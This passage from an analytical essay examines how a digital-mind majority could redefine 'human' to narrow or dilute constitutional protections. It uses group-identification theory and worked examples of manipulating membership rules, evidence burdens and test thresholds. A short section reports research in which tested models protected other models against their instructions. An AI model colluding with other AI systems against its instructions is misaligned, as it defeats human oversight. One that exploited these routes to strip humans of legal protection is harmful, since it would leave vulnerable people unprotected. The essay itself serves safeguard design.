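# How a digital majority could narrow or dilute the legal class of protected humans, and which safeguards resist it

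## The human-protection clause and the two ways to defeat it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. An upload is a digital mind made by scanning and emulating a particular human brain; other digital minds would have no human original. A hybrid has both biological human parts and artificial or non-human ones. An engineered being is a mind or organism that somebody designed, rather than a child of human parents or a copy of a human. The categories overlap, since a digital mind designed from scratch is also an engineered being.

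Philosophers already discuss how humans and digital minds could live under one legal order, although it is not settled whether any existing computer system has a mind in the morally important sense. A natural suggestion is that the constitution should protect humans as a class, guaranteeing their lives, some of their wealth and some say in public affairs. Such a guarantee depends on how the law defines "human". If digital minds held most of the votes, they might be unable to repeal the guarantee but still able to change the definition. They could exclude some humans, or admit so many newcomers that the guarantee is worth little to the people it first covered.

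### Why humans could become a small minority

Digital minds are expected to outnumber humans because software can reproduce much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and immediately, and that the stock of hardware can keep growing as long as its output pays for its manufacture. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Copied minds also need no nine-month pregnancy or childhood, because they start as adults.

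Suppose there are eight billion humans and one million digital minds, and the digital population doubles every month. After thirteen months there are about 8.2 billion digital minds, slightly more than there are humans. After twenty months there are about a trillion, and humans make up less than one per cent of the total. If the digital population doubled every year instead, reaching that point would take twenty years. These numbers are invented and are not a forecast, since hardware, energy or law could stop the growth at any point, but they show that a tiny minority can become a supermajority in a small number of doublings.

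Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on the principle of political equality, an enormous digital supermajority would be entitled to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property. In the later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making the original share one vote with the copies.

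### The parts of a protective clause

Suppose that a society does extend the vote to digital minds and, before it does so, writes this into its constitution:

> 1. Nobody may kill a human.
> 2. Humans together receive one per cent of public revenue, in equal shares.
> 3. No law on the use of the Earth's surface takes effect unless a majority of humans approve it.
> 4. "Human" means a being of the human kind. The legislature may specify this further by ordinary law, and the courts interpret it.
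> 5. Any amendment of paragraphs 1 to 3 requires nine-tenths of all voters and a majority of humans.

The clause sets out the protections, defines who holds them, and provides a procedure for changing or interpreting either. Drafters tend to focus on the protections, and here they have also entrenched them, making them harder to change than ordinary law. But they defined who holds the protections in one vague sentence, and an ordinary majority can decide what it means.

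The ban on killing is an immunity, and one person's immunity doesn't reduce another's. The ban can therefore cover a thousand beings or a trillion without becoming weaker for any of them, except through the strain on whoever enforces it.

The revenue share, by contrast, is a rival protection because the fund has a fixed size, so each member gets less as membership grows. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with a universal basic income. If fast-multiplying digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do, an equal stipend falls below what a human needs to survive and towards the much lower running costs of a digital mind.

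The power to approve land laws gives the group a veto, which its members exercise by voting. If enough newcomers join the group, they can outvote the original members and take control of the veto.

### Narrowing and dilution

The protected class is the set of beings to whom the clause applies. Narrowing means changing or applying the definition so that existing or future members fall outside it. Dilution means admitting newcomers so that the protection is worth less to the original members.

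Narrowing threatens marginal humans first. A marginal human is a biological human whose membership in the protected class could be contested under some criterion, such as a person in a coma or a person with extensive brain implants. The term describes legal exposure and implies nothing about worth. A statute that makes present awareness the test of being human could exclude the person in a coma, and one that requires an all-biological brain would exclude the person with implants. Narrowing can also happen without any living person losing protection. If the law admits new children only if they were conceived without genetic editing, and most parents edit, the class shrinks with each generation.

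A person removed by narrowing loses every protection. For those who remain, the effect depends on the protection. They keep their immunity, and their share of the fixed fund grows, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about the expulsions. Dilution leaves the ban on killing almost untouched, but each admission reduces existing members' shares of the fund, and once newcomers are the majority of the class, existing members can lose their veto entirely. A single statute can both dilute and narrow the class by declaring all uploads human and all people with more than a certain quantity of implants non-human.

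Neither definition mentions motive, because either change can be made in good faith. A change is strategic if its supporters want it for its effect on the protection, and in good faith if they want it because they think the old definition was wrong. Admitting uploads is the obvious example of a good-faith change. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that it could count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. Someone who has undergone the procedure will sincerely report being the same human as before. Bostrom and Shulman also defend the principle of substrate non-discrimination, that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on. A legislator who accepts all this will see the exclusion of uploads as an injustice and will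 vote in good faith to admit a billion of them, which reduces the original members' share as much as a strategic vote would.

One could in principle separate the two motives by asking whether the same people would support the new definition if it shifted no money or votes, but nobody can run that test on a legislature, and motives mix. A safeguard that works only against provable bad faith will therefore miss much of the danger. Equal moral status also does not settle every legal question. Bostrom and Shulman allow that copies from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power even if they have the same moral status as similar minds.

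### Why redefine what one could ignore?

Under the model clause, a majority would redefine "human" instead of repealing the guarantee because repeal needs the consent of the humans and a statute on the meaning of "human" does not. Redefinition would appeal to a majority even if both routes were equally difficult. The text of the guarantee stays in place, so nobody has to admit to breaking a promise, and courts and officials keep applying the same article. A change that affects only coma patients, or only the newest kind of upload, also gives most humans no immediate reason to fight it.

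A serious objection to these concerns is that the clause's wording makes no difference, because a majority strong enough to rewrite the definition of "human" is also strong enough to ignore the clause, and a majority that would respect the clause has no wish to change the definition.

This objection holds only at the extremes. If digital minds control the armed forces and the courts, and none of them would do anything to help humans, even the best definition will not protect humans. If nearly all of them are devoted to human welfare, a sloppy definition will do no harm. Between these extremes, the objection fails because the majority is not one agent with one will. Suppose that of every hundred digital minds, thirty want to be rid of the clause, twenty would defend humans in any event, and fifty go along with whatever the courts accept as lawful. Only thirty would support an open breach,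 but eighty would support or at least comply with a redefinition that the courts accept. Control over the definition is worth having because the law constrains this majority.

How likely is such a middle range? One consideration in its favour is that digital minds would hold property and make contracts under the same courts, so a flagrant breach would put their own rights in doubt. Another is that keeping the clause could be cheap. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving them 0.01 per cent and the rest to digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently. Given the wealth they expect digital minds to create, they think that the tiny slice might still be over 90 per cent as desirable from an ordinary human perspective. (It is a slice for a class, of course, and what one person gets out of it depends on who else is in the class.)

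Bostrom and Shulman, however, warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep their historical frequency but run on digital time, a normal human lifespan would contain an implausibly large number of them. If there is one revolution per two hundred years of experience, and digital minds think a thousand times faster than humans, a revolution would come about every ten weeks. A legal order that constrains the majority today would have to survive many of these upheavals. They propose "ultra-stable" institutions, which could include exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a constitution or the rights of a minority.

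Incorruptible enforcers would deal with open defiance, but they would also make the definition of "human" matter more, because they would reliably protect whatever they classify as human. Isaac Asimov anticipated this problem in his science fiction, where robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In his story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots have to work out which humans deserve a robot's obedience. They learn to judge by qualities of mind and disregard bodily form, and they conclude that they themselves are the true humans. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria are told that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human, and they attack visitors who don't. Both works change who counts as human without changing the wording of the First Law. The Solarian order is purely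 a narrowing. The earlier story begins by admitting newcomers but goes further than dilution, because the newcomers rank themselves first.

### Would digital minds act as a bloc?

A numerical majority has a political majority only if enough of its members vote the same way. Copying makes that easier than it has ever been among humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying a mind produces a population of identically motivated agents if its goals are non-indexical, meaning that they do not refer to the mind itself ("let there be more forests" rather than "let me be rich"). Self-regarding goals would instead make copies rivals, for example when each wants the same computer for itself. Minds of different designs may also have little in common, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some digital minds would differ more from one another than a human mind does from a cat's. Uploads, having once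 been human, might well side with humans.

Experiments on language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, offer indirect evidence on this question. The best known is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Five language models wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films to compete with human-written ones. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. The percentages show how often each group picked the item with the machine-written text.

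| Item | Writer of the machine text | Language models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89 | 36 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78 | 61 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70 | 58 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56 | 57 |

The gap is very large for product descriptions and absent for film descriptions written by GPT-3.5. The human baseline comes from only thirteen human assistants, six for each set of items. Some models also strongly tended to pick whichever text came first, which pulls the results towards an even split and may hide part of the preference. More important for politics, nobody told the models who had written each text, so the experiment measures a preference for a prose style. Laurito and colleagues concede that style may partly indicate quality. They also cannot say whether the models disfavour human writing as such or react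 to signs of particular social groups in it.

Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to test whether each model favoured its own prose more than the text's general appeal would predict. Across 21,828 valid choices, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero; the data could reliably have revealed an effect of about 3.4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest. All five models date from before 2025. The result offers limited reassurance about models forming a bloc, because a taste shared by models from different makers could put them on the same side even without loyalty, whereas a preference for their own prose would divide them.

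In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to loyalty. They sorted 64 agents built on language models into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between recipients. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the experimenters described the other group as entirely human, the favouritism disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of restraint towards humans, which applies only when an agent recognises that it is dealing with a human. If they are right, whoever controls the label "human" has some control over that restraint.

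There is also evidence that models side with each other against their instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested acted to protect another model. The researchers said this could reflect a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). A general aversion might also extend to humans.

None of these systems was voting on anyone's legal status, and the evidence does not establish that digital minds would form a bloc. But a redefinition may need only a small bloc. Suppose humans are one per cent of the electorate and all vote against a new definition, while the digital minds with no stake in the matter split evenly. The digital voters who favour the new definition would then win a simple majority if they outnumbered the humans, which could take little more than one digital mind in a hundred.

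## Rules for deciding who belongs, and how a majority can control them

A legislature that votes on the meaning of "human" combines many opinions about who belongs into one list of members. A membership rule is any procedure that does this, such as simple majority voting. Group identification, a branch of the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares such rules. In its basic model, each individual in a society judges who belongs to a certain group, including whether she herself does, and the rule determines the group from these judgments. The model leaves out what makes a being human, so it cannot settle who ought to belong. It does show which group each rule produces from a given set of opinions, and how somebody could steer the outcome.

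### The liberal rule

The philosopher Asa Kasher posed the problem in this form, and he and the economist Ariel Rubinstein then connected it to the theory of voting. The "J" in their title stands for any group whose boundary is a matter of opinion. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, mention Sikhs, whom somebody must identify if they are to be the guardians of certain temples, and Jews, whom Israel must identify to apply its Law of Return. They consider five conditions on a rule:

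- Consensus: if everyone considers a person a member, she is one, and if nobody does, she is not.
- Symmetry: two people who occupy the same position in the pattern of opinions are both in or both out.
- Monotonicity: gaining a supporter never costs anyone her membership, and losing one never earns it.
- Independence: whether a person is a member depends only on the opinions about her and on who else is a member.
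- The liberal principle: if anyone considers herself a member, the group is not empty, and if anyone considers herself a non-member, the group does not include everybody.

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only the liberal rule, under which you belong if and only if you say so, satisfies all five conditions. This holds even though one of the conditions, the liberal principle, looks weak, since it doesn't require that the person who claims membership be the one who gets it.

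To prove this, suppose that a rule satisfies the conditions but leaves out Ann, who considers herself a member. If we take away any support she has from other people, she is still out by monotonicity. We call the members at this point the insiders. Now suppose instead that Ann and the insiders each name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. By consensus, only Ann and the insiders can be members. By symmetry, they are all in or all out, and by the liberal principle the group can't be empty, so Ann is in. But only Ann supports Ann in either situation, and the other members are the same people in both. By independence, the result for her must therefore be the same in both, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument covers people who consider themselves non-members.

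Kasher and Rubinstein thought all five conditions were necessary. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) reports that Sung and Dimitrov later derived the liberal rule from symmetry, independence and the liberal principle alone. These results do not show that people should decide their own membership. Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise, and suggest that anyone who dislikes the liberal rule in a particular case should look for the condition they reject.

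For a clause that protects humans, the liberal rule would stop nearly all narrowing, because no majority could remove a human who claims to be one. It would do nothing against dilution, since a trillion digital minds could join by making the same claim. (How much a person's own claim should count is also at the centre of Finland's dispute over the Sámi electoral roll.)

The rule also fails some marginal humans. A person in a coma cannot claim membership, and if the law treats silence as a denial, she is excluded. A guardian could speak for her, but a legal order with guardians must give up symmetry. Fioravanti and Tohmé show that in a society of more than two people, once at least two of them each have the final say over somebody's membership, their own or another's, the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry. Giving up symmetry seems a small loss here, but the condition causes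 much more trouble once there are two hostile blocs.

### Giving other people a say

Most legal orders would not accept a bare claim. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, described a family of rules that runs from self-identification to majority voting, and in the version that Samet and Schmeidler published in 2003 they are known as consent rules. Each consent rule f(s,t) has two thresholds:

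- A person who claims membership gets it if at least s people, counting herself, consider her a member. Otherwise she is out.
- A person who denies being a member stays out if at least t people, counting herself, agree with her. Otherwise she is in, against her own opinion.

The threshold s is the support a claim needs, and t is the support a denial needs. Setting s = t = 1 gives the liberal rule. In a society with an odd number n of people, setting both thresholds at (n + 1)/2 gives simple majority voting. If s = n and t = 1, membership requires a unanimous vote, and if s = 1 and t = n, one vote in favour is enough.

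Samet and Schmeidler require that s + t be no greater than n + 2, because otherwise people could get in by denying that they belong. With five people and both thresholds at four, the condition fails because eight is more than seven. If Bea claims membership and has three supporters, counting herself, the rule excludes her because she needs four. If she instead denies being a member, she joins the two people who already rejected her. Three people are too few to uphold a denial, so the rule admits her.

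If the law counts the silence of the person in the coma as a denial, a high t keeps her in the class unless many people reject her. But neither threshold depends on who is already a member. A human whose membership nobody has ever questioned needs the same number of supporters, s, as a digital mind that started running this morning.

Majority voting can also produce a result that every voter rejects. Suppose three people agree that the group has some members and some non-members, but one names herself and the second person, another names the first and the third, and the last names the second and the third. Each person gets two of the three votes, so majority rule admits everybody. Kasher and Rubinstein report a theorem for societies that agree in this way, where the result must also include somebody and exclude somebody. If the rule satisfies consensus and judges each person only by the opinions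 about her, one individual dictates the result. *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) gives a direct proof.

A related defect appears when voters sort beings into kinds. Suppose one voter puts humans, hybrids and uploads into a single kind, another groups hybrids with humans only, and a third groups hybrids with uploads only. A majority of two to one then holds that hybrids are the same kind as humans, and another that uploads are the same kind as hybrids. But two of the three voters also deny that uploads are the same kind as humans. A court that combined the first two results would admit uploads against the majority's direct opinion. Kasher and Rubinstein report that in the general version of this problem, only oligarchies satisfy both consensus and independence. In an oligarchy, two beings are of the same kind if and only if every member of some fixed group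 thinks so.

### Starting from a core

Another approach begins with an initial group of members and lets them vouch for others. Dimitrov, Sung and Xu (2003), in *Procedural Group Identification*, study two versions. The consensus-start rule, which goes back to Kasher, begins with everyone whom the whole society accepts. The liberal-start rule begins with everyone who claims membership. Each rule then adds anyone whom at least one member accepts, and repeats this until there is nobody left to add.

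*Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) gives a five-person example in which a single set of opinions produces five different groups.

| Rule | Members |
|---|---|
| Liberal rule (s = 1, t = 1) | 1, 3, 4 |
| Consent rule with s = 1, t = 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Consent rule with s = 2, t = 1 | 1, 3 |
| Consensus-start | 2, 3, 5 |
| Liberal-start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Person 3 is the only one everybody accepts. She vouches for person 2, who vouches for person 5. The consensus-start rule therefore admits two people who do not consider themselves members and leaves out two who do.

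Under these rules, anyone linked to the core by a chain of vouching is a member, as Yang and Dimitrov (2022) show in *Group Control for Procedural Rules*. A single member can therefore open the class to outsiders. Suppose the core is eight billion humans and one of them accepts a trillion digital minds as human. The digital minds all become members after one round, even if every other human objects. Checking members' honesty would not solve the problem, because a member who sincerely considers digital minds human has the same effect as one who was bribed or threatened.

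The consensus-start rule is equally fragile in the other direction. If a single voter accepts nobody, then nobody has the whole society's approval, so the core is empty and the rule returns an empty group. One hostile digital mind with a vote could end the legal membership of every human. Junker (2022) notes in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* that core-based rules often produce a group that is either empty or very large.

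Kasher and Rubinstein also describe a stricter procedure, in which a newcomer must claim membership and be approved by all existing members. A single corrupt member can then no longer open the class but can close it to all newcomers, and a single outsider can still empty the core. Junker points out that their wording could require approval from every member or only from those who joined in the latest round. Under the second reading, the original members lose control of admissions as soon as the first newcomers arrive.

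### Changing who takes part

Someone who cannot change the rule may still change whose opinions it counts. *How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2018) began the study of this kind of manipulation. Its attacker wants certain individuals to become members, and can add a limited number of people from a given pool, remove a limited number, or split the society into two panels. After a split, each panel applies the rule to its own people, and those who pass judge one another in a final round.

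Splitting a group into panels can change the result even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose four people all reject everybody, themselves included, under a consent rule with t = 3. Every denial has four supporters, so nobody is a member. If one of the four is put on a panel by herself, her denial has only one supporter, which is too few, so she passes. On the other panel, each denial has three supporters, so all three people fail. The first person is then alone in the final round, where she passes again and becomes a member.

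Junker's overview also covers attackers who want to exclude people. The table combines the two sets of results. "Immune" means the attack never works. "Easy" means an efficient algorithm can find a successful attack whenever there is one. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. "Open" means the answer was unknown in 2022.

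| Rule | Getting people in by adding / deleting / splitting | Getting people out by adding / deleting / splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rule | immune / immune / immune | immune / immune / immune |
| s at least 3, t = 1 | hard / immune / immune | immune / hard / hard |
| s = 1, t at least 3 | immune / hard / hard | hard / immune / immune |
| s and t at least 3 | hard / hard / hard | hard / hard / hard |
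| Consensus-start | hard / easy / open | hard / easy / open |
| Liberal-start | hard / immune / immune | immune / easy / easy |

Under a consent rule, getting people out is the same problem as getting people in with the thresholds swapped and all opinions reversed, so two of the rows are mirror images. Thresholds of two are a special case. If t = 2, a person who denies membership gets in only if nobody else rejects her, so the attacker has to delete exactly those who do, which is easy. If s = 2, deletion is also an easy way to get people out. Under the liberal-start rule, an attacker gets people out by breaking the chains of vouching that connect them to the core.

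The liberal rule is immune to every type of control in this table, but it offers no resistance to dilution. The attacker in these models wants to change the status of people already in the society, and under the liberal rule their status depends on nobody else. However, each additional digital mind that claims to be human becomes a member on arrival.

A majority may not need to change the electorate if it can choose which question is put to a vote. Suppose the law requires a human to have both human descent and a human brain, and three judges are considering a patient with extensive implants. One judge thinks she passes both tests, another thinks she passes only the descent test, and the third thinks she passes only the brain test. If they vote on each test separately, she passes both by two votes to one. If they vote on whether she is human, she loses by two votes to one. Miller shows in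 *Group Identification* that a rule gives the same list of members however the question is divided only if a single opinion decides each person's case. If the rule also treats all voters alike, that opinion has to be the person's own.

### Why hard problems offer little protection

Junker takes a hardness result to mean that a rule offers at least some protection against the attack. This may be reasonable for ordinary elections, but it is much less reasonable when the attacker can create voters.

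Yang and Dimitrov's proof that adding people is hard relies on the attacker being able to add only a few voters, whose opinions are already fixed. Suppose three hundred people each need one more supporter. The attacker may add a hundred voters from a pool of three hundred, each of whom supports exactly three of those people. She has to find a hundred voters who together support all three hundred people without any overlap, and there may be no fast way to do so. An attacker who can design a digital mind doesn't have to search the pool. She can create one voter who supports all three hundred people, and make ten copies if some of them need ten more supporters.

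The problem can be manageable even for an attacker who has to take voters as they are. In the same paper, Yang and Dimitrov show that under consent rules, adding or deleting people is practical when the attacker wants to admit only a few individuals, because the difficult part of the calculation grows with the number of those individuals, not the whole population. They later proved the same for adding people under the two core-based rules. Splitting, however, can remain hard even with a single target.

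Opinions in real societies also tend to have a structure that makes the calculation easier. Suppose one could line up all beings from the most biological to the most artificial, so that each voter accepts one unbroken stretch of the line. The problem of adding people then becomes easy to solve under the consensus-start rule, but not under the liberal-start rule. If instead the beings each voter rejects form an unbroken stretch, the problem is easy under both rules.

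Changing existing minds can be simpler than adding new ones. Junker's overview includes attackers who pay separately for each opinion they change. Under consent rules this is easy whether the aim is to include people or exclude them, since the attacker only has to count how many opinions must change for each person and buy the cheapest. A company that could edit a single belief in the digital minds it runs would be in much the same position.

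The immunity results also assume that s and t stay fixed as the population changes. With s at 51, no number of hostile newcomers can remove a patient who claims membership and has 60 supporters. But constitutions usually express thresholds as shares, which lets newcomers vote members out. If 100 people vote by simple majority, 60 supporters are enough to keep her in, but if 30 more voters join and reject her, she needs 66. A fixed number prevents this, but it also allows any 51 digital minds that accept one another to join.

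### Two blocs and one threshold

The following result is derived here from the definition of consent rules and does not come from the literature above. Suppose H humans and D digital minds vote as two blocs, and each voter accepts everyone in their own bloc and no one in the other. Since everyone claims membership, only the threshold s matters.

Each human has H supporters and each digital mind has D. Keeping every human in requires s to be no greater than H, and keeping the digital minds out requires s to be greater than D. A threshold that does both must satisfy

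D < s ≤ H,

and once D is at least as large as H, no such number exists.

In the earlier example of monthly doubling, eight billion humans face about 4.1 billion digital minds after twelve months, and any threshold between those two numbers separates the groups. A month later the digital minds are ahead, at about 8.2 billion, and only these outcomes remain:

| Threshold s | Humans | Digital minds |
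|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 billion | in | in |
| Above 8 and up to 8.2 billion | out | in |
| Above 8.2 billion | out | out |

A simple majority of the combined population is about 8.1 billion, which falls in the middle row. Ordinary majority voting would therefore classify every digital mind as human and every human as not human. Writing the threshold as a percentage makes no difference, because the larger bloc also has the larger share.

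A more sophisticated rule of the same general kind would not help. If a rule treats all names alike and decides each person's membership only from the opinions about her, the result depends only on how many supporters she has. If an extra supporter never hurts a claimant's chances, any such rule that keeps humans in must also admit digital minds with at least as many supporters. The core-based rules also fail, because liberal-start admits everyone who claims membership, which everyone does, and consensus-start admits no one, since no one has the whole society's acceptance.

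Real blocs would be less disciplined, and some digital minds would surely accept that humans are human. Suppose that everyone accepts their own kind and may also accept the other. A human's support is then the whole population minus the digital minds who reject humans, and a digital mind's support is the whole population minus the humans who reject digital minds. A threshold can admit humans and exclude digital minds exactly when more humans reject digital minds than digital minds reject humans. The clause can therefore survive if few digital minds reject humans, but a small hostile minority of them is enough to defeat it. If eight billion humans all reject a trillion digital minds, a suitable threshold exists only while fewer than eight billion digital minds, or 0.8 per cent, reject humans. If half of the humans come to accept digital minds, the limit drops to 0.4 per cent.

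Digital minds that sincerely say they are not human don't contribute to the problem in the same way. A consent rule keeps them out of the protected class whenever at least t people agree that they are not human, and eight billion humans would agree.

### Ways out

One safeguard is to count only the opinions of existing members. If the eight billion humans are the only members, and each supports every human and no digital mind, then any threshold from one to eight billion supporters admits all humans and excludes all digital minds, however many digital minds there are. This rule does not treat voters symmetrically, and it can amount to what Kasher and Rubinstein call an oligarchy. It need not encourage people to lie about their opinions, however. Cho and Saporiti show that some rules that weigh opinions unequally give no incentive to lie.

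Letting members decide who is a member sounds circular. Samet and Schmeidler illustrate the problem with the example of defining who is a hobbit. One of their solutions is to require that, once the rule has identified the hobbits, the result would stay the same if non-hobbits changed their opinions. They use their account of self-determination to derive the liberal rule, which meets this requirement because nobody's opinion about anybody else counts. A constitution could avoid the circle more directly by fixing a list of members at a founding date and letting only the people on it vote.

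The date matters because without it, newcomers could vote on whom to admit next. If eight billion humans admit nine billion uploads in good faith, uploads become the majority of members, and they may accept kinds of digital mind that most humans would have refused. Counting only members also does little to protect marginal humans, even from other humans. If people need the support of half the members to stay in the class, five billion humans who think a permanent coma ends membership can remove everyone in that condition.

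The other solution is to set different thresholds for admission and removal. The law would presume that members stay in and outsiders stay out, and would require a certain number of votes to change either status. This differs from choosing different values for s and t, because a consent rule requires both sitting members and applicants to have s supporters. If everyone votes, the digital bloc can cast D votes to admit itself and D votes to remove humans, so each threshold must be greater than D.

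Such thresholds always exist in theory, because the whole population is larger than D, but they have to rise as the digital population grows. Requiring nine-tenths of all votes for both admission and removal protects eight billion humans only while there are fewer than 72 billion digital minds. In the example of monthly doubling, the digital population is about 66 billion after sixteen months and 131 billion after seventeen, so this requirement lasts only four months longer than a single threshold did. Against a trillion digital minds, the threshold would have to exceed 99.2 per cent. Honest objections from less than 1 per cent of voters could then block any admission, including that of an upload whom nearly all humans regard as one of their own.

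A law could combine the two approaches by letting only people on a founding roll vote on admission and allowing removal only with the member's consent. The size of the digital population would then not affect either decision. But if the voters admitted someone by mistake or under pressure, no later vote could remove that person without their consent.

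## Narrowing: how members are reclassified out of the class

Under the rules described so far, beings are judged one at a time, but a legislature can also narrow a protected class by passing a general criterion and leaving officials to apply it. The model clause lets it do so by ordinary law. Such a law could test people's minds or bodies, require evidence, restrict what parents pass on, or reward people who leave the class. All the future laws described below are invented.

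### Tests of mind and body

Suppose a law defines a human as a being who can understand information and use it to make everyday decisions. Its drafters only want to settle the status of lab-grown brain tissue, and nearly everyone alive meets the criterion. Officials need a way to apply it, so they adopt a test with a pass mark. The legislature can then shrink the class by raising the pass mark.

Suppose also that the scores of eight billion humans form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the mark rises 15 points at a time.

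| Pass mark | Humans below it | Share of remaining members whom this step removes |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 11 million | 0.1% |
| 70 | 182 million | 2.1% |
| 85 | 1.27 billion | 13.9% |
| 100 | 4 billion | 40.6% |

Each step removes only a minority of the people still in the class, but together the steps remove half of humanity. If the law tied the mark to the average score of the whole population, the mark would rise without further votes as more capable digital minds joined. The mistake is to make membership depend on performance at all, because by the time somebody proposes a mark of 85, people have already accepted that a person can score too low to count as human.

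A limit on artificial parts has a different weakness, because its effect depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a person legally stops being human once implants do more than half the work of her brain. After a stroke, a woman receives an implant that takes over from damaged tissue, and her doctors extend it as she ages. If the implant weighs 28 grams and her brain 1,400, it is 2 per cent of her brain by weight, but it might perform most of the calculations. An agency that had measured the implant's share by weight could reclassify her by counting calculations instead, without changing the limit of one half. She may not be able to avoid this by refusing the next extension, if she would lose the ability to speak without it.

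A legal limit on genetic edits can exclude later generations because edits accumulate. Suppose the law counts people as human if they have at most 20 inherited edits, and each generation of parents adds eight. If both parents carry the same edits in both copies of each edited gene, their children inherit all of them. The first edited generation has eight edits, the second has 16, and the third has 24. The third generation is therefore no longer legally human, although nobody has lowered the limit.

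A milder-looking law would suspend a person's membership during a long coma and restore it when she wakes. Losing her vote on land laws would do her little harm, since she could not cast it anyway. But she would also lose the protection of the ban on killing, and if someone killed her during the suspension, she could never regain it. Many legal systems already let doctors withdraw treatment from some patients in this condition, but under rules that still treat the patient as a person. The suspension would remove that status.

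Cryopreservation means storing a body or brain at a very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive it. Nobody has yet revived a person this way, and today the procedure begins only after legal death. If revival became possible, a law that suspended membership in the protected class until revival would let whoever decides when revival is safe and affordable also decide how long the suspension lasts. A digital majority might also find it hard to take seriously a promise to someone stored for fifty years, because that time would seem like fifty thousand years to minds that think a thousand times faster than humans.

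### Evidence, descent and renunciation

A legislature can narrow the class without changing the definition of a human by requiring more proof. Suppose everyone must show a birth record, a genetic sample from a parent and a brain scan. If 95 per cent of humans can supply each item, and lacking one item is unrelated to lacking another, only 86 per cent can supply all three. About 1.1 billion people would meet the definition but be unable to prove it. They might include orphans, refugees and anyone whose local registry burned down.

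Repeated checks have a similar effect even when each one is rarely wrong. If a test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of humans, everyone takes it every five years, and a rejection is final, about 15 per cent of people will lose their membership within eighty years. Both schemes fail because the law makes individuals bear the consequences of missing or mistaken evidence. A presumption of membership would shift that burden away from them.

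Rules of descent, such as the earlier example of a law that admits only unedited children, narrow the class more slowly. When such a law passes, everyone who could object keeps their status, because it excludes only people who have not been born. People who expect to have edited children might object on their behalf, but others have less reason to.

The last route is to have members sign away their own membership. A government could offer twenty years' income to anyone who gives it up, or grant medical licences only to non-members. The payment may be a fair trade for a rich person, but someone whom the same government has left without an income hardly has a free choice, because the government controls both the offer and the alternative. The damage is greater if the signature also binds the signer's descendants, who receive nothing.

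### Who goes first, and why scales move

A majority that wanted to exclude all humans would still do best to begin with marginal cases. In the earlier example, half of the digital minds go along with whatever the courts accept as lawful. No court could plausibly read the clause's phrase "a being of the human kind" to exclude eight billion ordinary people. But a judge might sincerely conclude that it excludes a body with no remaining capacity for consciousness, because serious moral arguments support that view. People in comas are also few, cannot campaign, and depend on others to bring their cases.

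The first exclusion changes which cases are borderline. While the dispute is about people in permanent comas, a man with advanced dementia is plainly human, because he is awake and knows his daughter's voice. Once the law requires some mental capacity, his becomes the borderline case, and a lawyer can argue that he differs only in degree from people the courts have already excluded.

Defining the protected class by a cutoff on a scale makes it easy for a majority to narrow the class. The legislature, or an agency acting for it, can change the cutoff and leave the rest of the law as written. Opponents also find each change hard to attack on principle, since they cannot explain why 70 is the right mark and 71 is wrong. Narrowing is not inevitable, though. Many numerical limits in law, including age limits, stay the same for decades, usually because nobody gains much from moving them.

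An all-or-nothing criterion, such as birth from a human mother, has no numerical threshold to adjust. To exclude anyone who meets it, the legislature must replace the criterion itself, and everyone can see that change. But such a criterion can fail suddenly when technology changes. The first children from artificial wombs would all be excluded, even if they were ordinary in every other way.

### Loss of status under Canada's Indian Act

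Canada's Indian Act has used several of these routes, and officials have counted many of the people affected. The Act dates from 1876 and gives the federal government sweeping powers over First Nations, including the power to define who qualifies for recognition, as Passafiume (2026) explains in *Carney says Ottawa's Indian Act review might not end up abolishing the law*. People who qualify can join the Indian Register and then have what is commonly called Indian status. ("Indian" is the Act's own legal term, and many people find it offensive.)

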